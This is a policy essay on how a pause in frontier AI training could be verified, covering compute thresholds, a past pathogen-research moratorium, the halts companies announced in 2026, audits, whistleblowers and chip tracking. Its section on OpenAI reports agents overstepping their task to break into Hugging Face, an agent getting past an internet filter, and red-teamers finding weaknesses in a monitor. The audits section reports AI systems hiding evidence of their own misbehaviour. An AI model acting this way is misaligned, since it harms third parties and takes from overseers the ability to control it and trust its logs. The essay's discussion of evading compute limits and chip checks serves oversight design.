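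The Commission applies a different rule to companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission made the threshold relative to treat small and large models alike, since running the same data through a larger model takes more compute. It expects that few modifications reach the threshold today.

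The one-third threshold would be a poor rule for a pause. An outsider could add just under 3×10^25 FLOP, a third of Alpha's compute, without counting as the maker of a new model. That is nearly three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The guidelines also don't explain what happens when several outsiders modify a model in turn. Four unrelated companies could each add 2.9×10^25 FLOP, staying below the threshold individually but bringing Alpha's total to 2.06×10^26. The Commission could still treat a coordinated chain as one project, because it describes the threshold as indicative and judges each case individually.

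Small modifications can matter too. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary by lawyers on Technology's Legal Edge, mentions institutions that quickly changed what open-weights models could do by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute. A threshold low enough to catch every important modification would therefore probably also catch a great many trivial ones.

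### What counts as training compute

Counting compute by lineage works only if people agree on what to count. The Commission offers two ways to estimate training compute, one of which starts from the model. For a common type of language model, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in roughly six operations per token. If Alpha has a trillion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens, its training compute is about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5×10^13, or 9×10^25 FLOP.

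The other method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 25,000 of them would take about twelve weeks to train Alpha. An inspector could perhaps count the chips, but would depend on the company's logs for the other figures, and especially for which project used the chips each week.

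The Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten for training, it must count the compute used to write all 100, unless the examples are publicly available. If it combines the weights of several models or starts from existing weights, it must include the compute used to train them. A company therefore couldn't avoid the count by training three models side by side and merging them.

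But providers need not count tests that only diagnose a model, or exploratory research that improves a model only through what the staff learn from it. This is sensible in a law about reporting, since nobody could assign every failed experiment to a particular model. During a pause, however, a company would have a reason to classify as much of its work as it could under testing or exploration.

The Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A developer that reported 8×10^25 FLOP in good faith could have used up to 1.04×10^26, which is over the limit in the example. A pause with the same tolerance would need a lower limit or better measurement.

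### What counting by lineage misses

A model's lineage follows its weights, but a developer can pass on what the model has learned without passing on the weights. Suppose the company has already built Gamma and now distills it, training a new model, Delta, from random weights on a large collection of Gamma's answers. None of Delta's weights come from Gamma, so the compute count for its lineage starts again at zero, even though Delta has learned from a model that took 2.7×10^26 FLOP to build. The Commission would count the compute used to generate Gamma's answers if the company kept them private, but it tells providers they need not count the compute used to train Gamma.

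A stricter rule could add all of Gamma's compute to Delta's total, but it would need a limit on how many of Gamma's answers Delta can learn from before this happens. The public internet is full of text that chatbots wrote, so almost any new model has learned a little from older ones, and nobody could work out how much of each older model's compute to add.

Developers can also carry research findings from one model to the next without leaving a trace in the weights. A company could run hundreds of small experiments during a pause, find a better training method, and apply it on the day the pause ends. Every experiment would have been legal, and because the next model would start from random weights, the compute used in those experiments would not count toward its total.

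A developer can also make a model more useful without training it, for example by giving it access to tools or data, or by combining it with other software. None of these changes adds to a count of training compute. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated each of them as a "post-training modification", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. But read literally, that definition would include connecting a chatbot to a company's calendar, and a pause that forbade such changes would halt much of the software industry.

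Even for ordinary continued training, somebody has to establish which weights a run began with. An inspector with access to both models' weights could compare them, since light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their old values. After as much further training as Beta received, the resemblance might be much weaker. Logs from the start of the run would help, because a model with random weights gets almost everything wrong at first, while one that starts with Alpha's weights performs well from the beginning. But the developer keeps those logs, so the inspector would also need a way to confirm that they are complete and genuine.

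### The gain-of-function funding pause

The United States has already run a research moratorium whose effect depended almost entirely on its definitions. On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at laboratories, the government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017. People usually call this work "gain-of-function research", but that term would have been too broad to use as a legal boundary. The U.S. Government (2014) defined gain of function in an official FAQ as any modification that gives a biological agent new or enhanced activity, which covers a good deal of ordinary laboratory biology.

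The pause covered much less. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more easily transmitted between them, by the respiratory route. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Work on other pathogens could continue, as could work that might make one of these three spread by another route. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reported that studies of naturally occurring strains could also continue, unless the researchers had reason to expect the work to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible.

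The words "reasonably anticipated" made an experiment's status depend on a prediction. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* instead summarised the scope as projects in which the *intent* was to enhance the virus. The two tests can give different answers when a scientist only wants to learn how a virus infects cells but knows that the experiment could make it spread more easily. An outside reviewer can judge a research plan's likely results more easily than its author's intent.

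The drafters of an AI pause would face the same choice. A pause on "research intended to advance the frontier" would let a company argue about its motives. If the pause instead covered "training that the developer should expect to produce a model above a stated level", a reviewer could examine evidence such as the planned compute, the starting weights and the results of smaller runs. The reviewer would still get some predictions wrong, because models are sometimes more capable than their developers expected.

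Only the Department of Health and Human Services had funded the projects that prompted the funding pause, but the officials who wrote it applied it to every federal agency so that nobody would think another agency could pay for the forbidden work. They allowed an exception if the head of an agency judged a project "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". An AI pause would probably also need an exception for urgent security work, and every developer would have a reason to apply for it.

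Even with the boundary drawn this carefully, the announcement left many researchers unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Years later, *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* still argued for a more precise definition of which experiments should raise concern. It also describes an earlier, voluntary pause in 2012, when influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible in mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months while people argued about whether and how the work should go on.

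When the government lifted its own pause, it replaced the list of three viruses with a general category, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains. Officials would now review funding for work on enhanced "potential pandemic pathogens", defined as those likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The new definition could cover a virus that nobody had thought to list in 2014, but applying it required more judgment. AI rules involve a similar trade-off, because a FLOP limit is easier to apply than a limit on dangerous capabilities but also easier to work around.

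In 2014 the government was paying for the research, so it could stop much of the work by withholding money. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. Frontier AI developers, however, fund their training runs with money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted them to stop would have to pass a law defining the forbidden work and then check whether they were doing it.

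## What could anyone check of the pauses that companies announced in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work in the second half of 2026. Each company set the terms of its own pause and judged whether it was keeping to them, and in most cases outsiders had only its word that anything had stopped.

### OpenAI's halts

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, but the attack went beyond their assigned task, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In response, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI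 also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

"Deployment-focused" presumably means training that prepares a model for release. If so, OpenAI could continue pre-training and reinforcement learning for research, and customers could keep using its existing models. The company announced the pause on 18 August, after the pause had begun, and chose when the large run restarted.

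METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack itself, including how the agents had behaved and worked together. METR's *Featured Research* dates the investigation to 26 August. The investigation provides independent evidence about why OpenAI paused, but it doesn't show whether the training stopped.

OpenAI's September pause was wider. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead linked the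 pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

Taken literally, OpenAI's wording covers more than most proposals for a pause would, because it includes some inference. But "most capable models" could mean one model or several, and the wording excludes weaker models and inference without tools. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so it would decide for itself when the pause ended. Customers might have noticed if a released model had lost its tools, but they could not see what OpenAI was doing with unreleased models.

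The third halt was a delay in release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. As with any delayed release, outsiders could check only that the model had not gone on sale, and they could not see the test results.

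Two outsiders spent three weeks in 2026 testing OpenAI's internal safeguards. One worked for METR and the other for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehaviour, and METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. Their job was to test that system, not to find out whether training had stopped. But the weaknesses should concern anyone who wants to rely on OpenAI's internal records to verify a pause.

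### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic has published more about its postponement. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the move from November. The company wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment before training began. By its own count, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

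Anthropic also held back the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and it postponed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to allow more testing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

Much of Anthropic's work continued, including the smaller-scale research. The company released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The postponed run had been due to start that month. In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security work has progressed far enough, and UA.News reports that Amodei will extend the delay if it hasn't.

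He argues that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic gave up something of value, which makes the claim a little more believable than a promise that required no sacrifice. The share price doesn't show how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

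The 14-day rule, which keeps each new frontier model out of capability research, would be harder to check than the postponement. An outsider would have to know when training ended and see a record of every job that used the model in the next two weeks, including each job's purpose, since safety work is exempt. The release date doesn't show when training ended, because a company may release a model long after training it. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei names nobody who will check the 14 days or publish such a record.

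### The unpublished schedule

Tech Trenches' more basic objection to the postponement is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Anthropic supplied both of the dates needed to calculate the delay, and gave them only as months. A run that moved from 1 November to 31 January would start thirteen weeks late, while one that moved from 30 November to 1 January would start less than five weeks late. Anthropic says the delay is "at least six weeks", which rules out the shorter one, but that figure also comes from the company.

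The best reason to believe the delay happened is that Anthropic had already disclosed it in a prospectus, which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the American public. In the prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" decided to delay pre-training a new frontier model "for more than a month". Under American securities law, investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus if it would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Anthropic went on to raise about $81 billion, so it had a strong reason not to invent the delay. Tech Trenches, although hostile to the company, accepts for this reason that "something was moved".

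Anthropic's prospectus is probably the best public evidence for any of the 2026 halts, but it shows only that by late October the company was telling investors it had postponed a large training run. Anthropic filed it before the delay ended, so it can't show that the company kept to the delay after filing. An investor who suspected a lie would have to sue and obtain Anthropic's internal records through the court, which could take years.

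A company could easily fix part of this problem by giving its training schedule to an outside party before it had any reason to announce a delay. That party could later confirm the original date without publishing the rest of the plan.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR came closer than any other outsider to seeing how Anthropic trains its models. It worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. It was studying how much AI sped up Anthropic's own research, not whether the company was keeping to a pause, but its experience shows how much an invited outsider can find out.

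METR had extensive access. Its list, which Zvi quotes, includes test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, forecasts of a future model's results, records of how much code staff had written, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic and METR agreed on the scope of the interviews beforehand and left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to share information it considered too sensitive.

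METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the rest of its evidence, METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

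METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which matters for any pause that relies on compute limits. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain. It also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and could overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, METR cautioned, which would make the later period look faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

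The assessment also revealed training that the public could not have seen. METR's data included three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. The company therefore finished the last one at about the time Amodei was urging the industry to slow down, or a few weeks later. This did not break any promise, since he had not offered to stop training, but someone who followed only Anthropic's releases would have underestimated its progress. Anthropic's safety report for a released model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it had included unreleased models.

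The dates also give an idea of how restrictive the 14-day rule might be. If Anthropic had applied it to all three models, the company would have kept whichever model was newest out of capability research for a total of 42 days in about four months.

None of this confirms the postponement. METR finished its work before November, so it could not have observed whether Anthropic started the run on the original date. Its measurement of progress is also far too imprecise to reveal a six-week delay. Six weeks is about 12% of a year, so even if Anthropic had made no progress in that time, an acceleration of 1.9 would have fallen only to about 1.7, well inside METR's confidence interval.

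### What Anthropic redacted

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic got the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR acknowledged in its summary that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

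Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable defence of these redactions, since a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help competitors do the same. It would be a much weaker reason to withhold the facts that someone checking a pause needs most, such as the date a run started and roughly how many chips it used.

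Some outside reviews leave out less. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Companies probably lose less by publishing evidence about misbehaving agents than by explaining how they train models faster.

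Even with the redactions, METR was able to conclude that the public risk report Anthropic issued in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story carried by KSL. A reader of Anthropic's publications could not have found this out, because METR relied on comparing the public report with a private version and other internal data.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on the companies for access to their models and free use of them in its research. An assessor that needs to be invited back may be reluctant to offend the company. METR's verdict on the August report suggests that it is willing to risk offense, but a government relying on a pause would presumably want assessors that the company couldn't refuse.

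### How embedded evaluators would differ

METR described its flow of information from Anthropic as relatively narrow. Much of it came through two of the company's researchers, who gathered data and met with METR frequently. An assessor working this way learns what it thinks to ask about and what the company agrees to provide. If Anthropic had been running a project that never came up in those conversations, METR could easily have missed it.

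Embedded evaluators would have continuous, employee-like access and no fixed departure date. Amodei wants them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. During a pause, they could look at the queue of jobs waiting for chips, read planning documents and sit in on meetings. They would also still be there when a postponed run began. McCandlish said that METR's assessment was separate from this arrangement.

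Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman promised in September that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's proposal, but Alberto reports no matching commitment from either.

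Evaluators may not yet have "employee-like access." Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but says that the companies are not fully keeping it. They have let evaluators in, but full access is expensive and annoying because they have intellectual property to protect. Competitors would pay a great deal for what an ordinary researcher at either company knows.

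The companies have reason to worry about secrets, because each additional person with access is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to a company's weights would be a much more attractive target.

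An evaluator could confirm a pause without revealing much. A statement such as "this company started no pre-training run before 15 January" contains no trade secret. It would be credible only if the evaluator had enough access to know that it was true and could publish it without the company's approval. Issuing the same short statement every month would help, because outsiders would notice if one were missing, whereas they might never learn that a company had blocked a single report.

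Even with good access to one company, a handful of evaluators can't follow everything that thousands of employees do. They would also see little of the work that a contractor or sister company does elsewhere, unless their access covers it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

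The accord mainly widens the group of companies that have endorsed an outside check, which now includes Google, Meta and xAI. Before the accord, outside scrutiny depended on each company's separate promises, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made the firmest ones. The board committee could also matter, because directors who receive a bad audit finding can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it.

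But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and said he would name someone to oversee it. He has also rejected calls for a slowdown. An auditor has to measure a company against some standard, and the accord's reported terms don't include a pause. Under the accord, an auditor could at most confirm that a company followed its own rules for halting work, if it has any.

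### Audits

An audit of a pause would compare records that different people keep for different reasons. Engineers log the jobs that run on the chips, the finance department records payments for power and rented computers, and managers record which staff are assigned to each project. A company that secretly continued a large training run would have to falsify all these records consistently.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 16.8 million chip-hours a week. If the job logs account for only 15 million, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 1.8 million, much as nuclear inspectors ask about missing uranium. Some chips will have been idle or broken, but if the company can't show that this explains the gap, the auditor has reason to investigate.

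This method works less well against false labels. If the company logged a forbidden run as safety research, the totals would still add up. The auditor would have to examine what the run did, which requires technical skill and deeper access. An audit also covers only the computers that the company has disclosed.

The logs may not be trustworthy, even if the company's staff are honest. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record what those systems do as critical to security. If AI agents run many of a company's training jobs, an auditor needs to know whether those agents can edit the logs.

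Audits are good at exposing weak arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the company's staff survey, which had a small sample and poorly framed questions.

### Staff interviews

Interviews are unreliable when the question calls for an estimate. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into them, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

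Questions about a pause can be much easier for staff to answer. An engineer may not know whether AI has doubled the pace of research, but she will know whether she worked on a large pre-training run last week. Anthropic's transfers to safety work would make a good test. An interviewer could ask the people who moved when they did so, what they had been doing before and who does that work now. If their old project had continued with other staff, several of them would probably know.

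Such interviews would count as evidence only if the interviewer chose whom to talk to and met them without a manager in the room. They would also have to cover training schedules, which a company might well consider too sensitive. Employees may also have been told to describe a project in a particular way, and they may believe the description.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can report work that an auditor never thought to look for. The chance that someone will depends heavily on how many people know about the work. Suppose 100 employees know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If only ten employees know, it falls to about 10%. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues tend to share the same loyalties and fears, and many of them own shares in the company, so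 their decisions are not independent.

Anthropic's restricted clusters are meant to protect its weights from theft. One way to do that is to give fewer employees access to them, but then fewer employees would be able to notice a broken pause.

Whistleblowers have only partial legal protection. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees for telling the state's attorney general or certain other authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who helps run the training might not qualify.

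Breaking a voluntary pause is also not illegal in itself. But SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could argue that a false claim to have paused is one of them. Since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, its employees have had a stronger legal route for reporting such a claim. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and the SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. An employee who knew that the prospectus's claim of a delay was false would therefore have some protection and a financial reason to report it.

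AI company employees have spoken publicly about the danger of AI. More than a thousand signed the July statement on pacing, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning. They could do this without disclosing confidential facts about a training run, but an employee reporting a breached pause might have to disclose them. If nobody reports a breach, the company may be complying, or the few people who know otherwise may have decided that they have too much to lose.

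## Can AI development be tracked through chips and data centers?

Most plans for verifying a pause start with the hardware because a company can't train a frontier model without chips. Other companies make those chips, ship them and supply the power to run them. Each keeps its own records, which can provide evidence even if no whistleblower comes forward.

### Why compute is the usual point of control

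Inspectors can detect a large group of chips because it fills a building and gives off a lot of heat, and they can count the chips inside. A government can also withhold chips by blocking a sale, since the buyer can't copy a chip like a file. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that frontier AI requires compute and that developers' reliance on it is set to grow.

Only a few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones but doesn't manufacture them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, traces the rest of the chain. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses them to produce almost all advanced processors and also dominates the packaging step that joins processors to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix,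 Samsung and Micron) make the high-speed memory. A verifier with access to these companies could count nearly every new frontier chip before a customer received it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

Chinese chips would be the main gap in a registry of AI chips. The Townhall column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's records would include none of them. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could also count chips at Chinese factories. Otherwise, the registry would cover only chips that pass through Western, Taiwanese and Korean suppliers.

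### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

The more hardware a forbidden training run needs, the easier it is to notice. Suppose a run uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, and each chip sustains 4×10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. The run then takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, which is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 MW.

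That is a lot for an ordinary building but little for a frontier data center. The research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data center in September 2026, at about 946 MW. A site that size could hold about 680,000 of the chips in this example and finish the run in just over four days. A company with a giant declared site would therefore have little reason to build a secret one, unless inspectors could tell what the declared chips were computing.

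A developer who wanted to hide the run could split it across several sites. With ten sites, each would need about 2,900 chips and 4 MW, provided that the sites could train one model together over ordinary network connections. The developer could also train more slowly, since the same run spread over a full year needs only about 8,000 chips and 11 MW in total.

The amount of hardware needed to violate a training limit depends on how high the limit is, and proposed limits vary a thousandfold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions above, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes 290,000 chips and 400 MW, while one of 10^24 FLOP takes 290 chips and 0.4 MW. The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis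 and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for a coalition led by the United States and China. A lower limit stops more of the dangerous work, but it also makes each violation much harder to find because a run that breaks it can use far fewer chips and much less power.

### How a chip registry would work

A registry would begin at the factory, where the manufacturer would give each chip a serial number and report how many it had made. Each chip needs a set amount of high-speed memory, so sales by the three makers of that memory would provide a rough check on the manufacturer's figure.

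Next, the registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that verifiers track every new AI chip from testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. By default, they would not allow transfers outside the system. MIRI's draft treaty requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about two servers).

Inspectors could visit data centers to count the chips, check their serial numbers, and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately if they had access. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip on every visit. If 1% of a site's chips were missing, a random check of 300 positions would find at least one gap about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). If only 0.1%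 were missing, the same check would find one about 26% of the time.

A serial number on a label is easy to forge, but many modern AI chips can prove their identity electronically. The chip signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature without learning the key. This also makes it possible to check a chip's location remotely. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times how long the chip takes to reply with its authenticated identity.

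A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Someone cheating can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but can't make the signal travel faster. However, they could extract the chip's secret key and put it in another machine near the server, which would reply while the real chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and say chips probably need better protection against tampering.

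This kind of check suits export controls better than a pause. Officials enforcing an export ban mostly need to know that a chip isn't in the wrong country, but for a pause they need to know which building it is in. A company could move chips from a declared data center to a warehouse in the next town with little effect on the reply time. Scher and Thiergart count the imprecision as a possible advantage, since revealing only a chip's general location is less intrusive. Inspectors and cameras would then be needed to establish which building the chip is in. An owner could also unplug a chip, so the registry would need a rule for how long a chip can go without replying before someone looks for it.

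Finally, owners have to report when they sell or destroy chips. A sale should probably count only once the buyer confirms it, so that the seller stays responsible for the chip until then. Destruction needs a witness, because a company could hide chips by claiming to have scrapped them.

Inspectors can use these reports to check whether any chips are missing, much as they do for uranium. In a country with a million registered chips, even a 1% shortfall would be 10,000 chips, enough to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days.

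### How many chips smugglers move

Smuggling under existing US export controls shows where such a system would be weakest. Grunewald says a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, points out in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that American rules already require exporters to trace their customers down the supply chain, but enforcement of the rules on resellers and distributors still has gaps.

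Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The office of Republican senator Mike Rounds refers to reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. But Chinese procurement records reveal very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026) used them to identify only 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions had bought over about seven months.

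The C4ADS figures work out to about $30,000 a chip. At that price, $1 billion buys 33,000 chips, slightly more than the 29,000 needed for the run in the example. The real number was perhaps lower, because smugglers charge a premium and often sell whole servers. Still, if the Financial Times figure is roughly right, smugglers have already moved enough chips in one season to train a model above California's threshold.

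Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The 2026 charges involved servers from Super Micro, and two senators then challenged Nvidia's claim that it hadn't known about the diversion. Nvidia replied that it complies strictly with export rules and gives no service or support for diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Refusing support might inconvenience buyers of smuggled chips, but it doesn't reveal where the chips are.

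### The American bills on chip location

Congress was still considering a response in early December 2026. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Accounts of the bill differ on whether it would require location verification. Supporters on the House committee on China said that it would have the Commerce Department implement location verification and make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and would accept some of their existing security practices instead. The department would have a year to finalise rules on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user, and could waive some requirements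 that hurt American competitiveness. If ZDNet Korea's account is right, the bill might improve reporting but produce little of the technical evidence that a registry needs.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the act is in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. The White House had not endorsed any of the three. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the pending measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Earlier in the year, the Senate had separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and sent it to the House. That bill would pay people who report illegal exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

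The chip industry's trade association, quoted in a Townhall column, calls the proposed security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" is too strong for signal timing, which companies already use commercially and researchers have demonstrated on H100s. The word is fairer when applied to whether the method would withstand a government determined to defeat it.

The columnist also warns that customers may turn to other suppliers. In 1998 he voted to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. If buyers abandoned tracked American chips for untracked Chinese ones, a verifier would know about fewer chips than before. An American law can't prevent this, but an agreement that covered every major manufacturer would largely avoid the problem.

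Even a strict Chip Security Act would provide only part of the chip registry that a pause would need. The act is meant to keep exported chips from reaching unauthorized users, so it would not cover the chips that American companies use at home.

### How inspectors might find an undeclared data center

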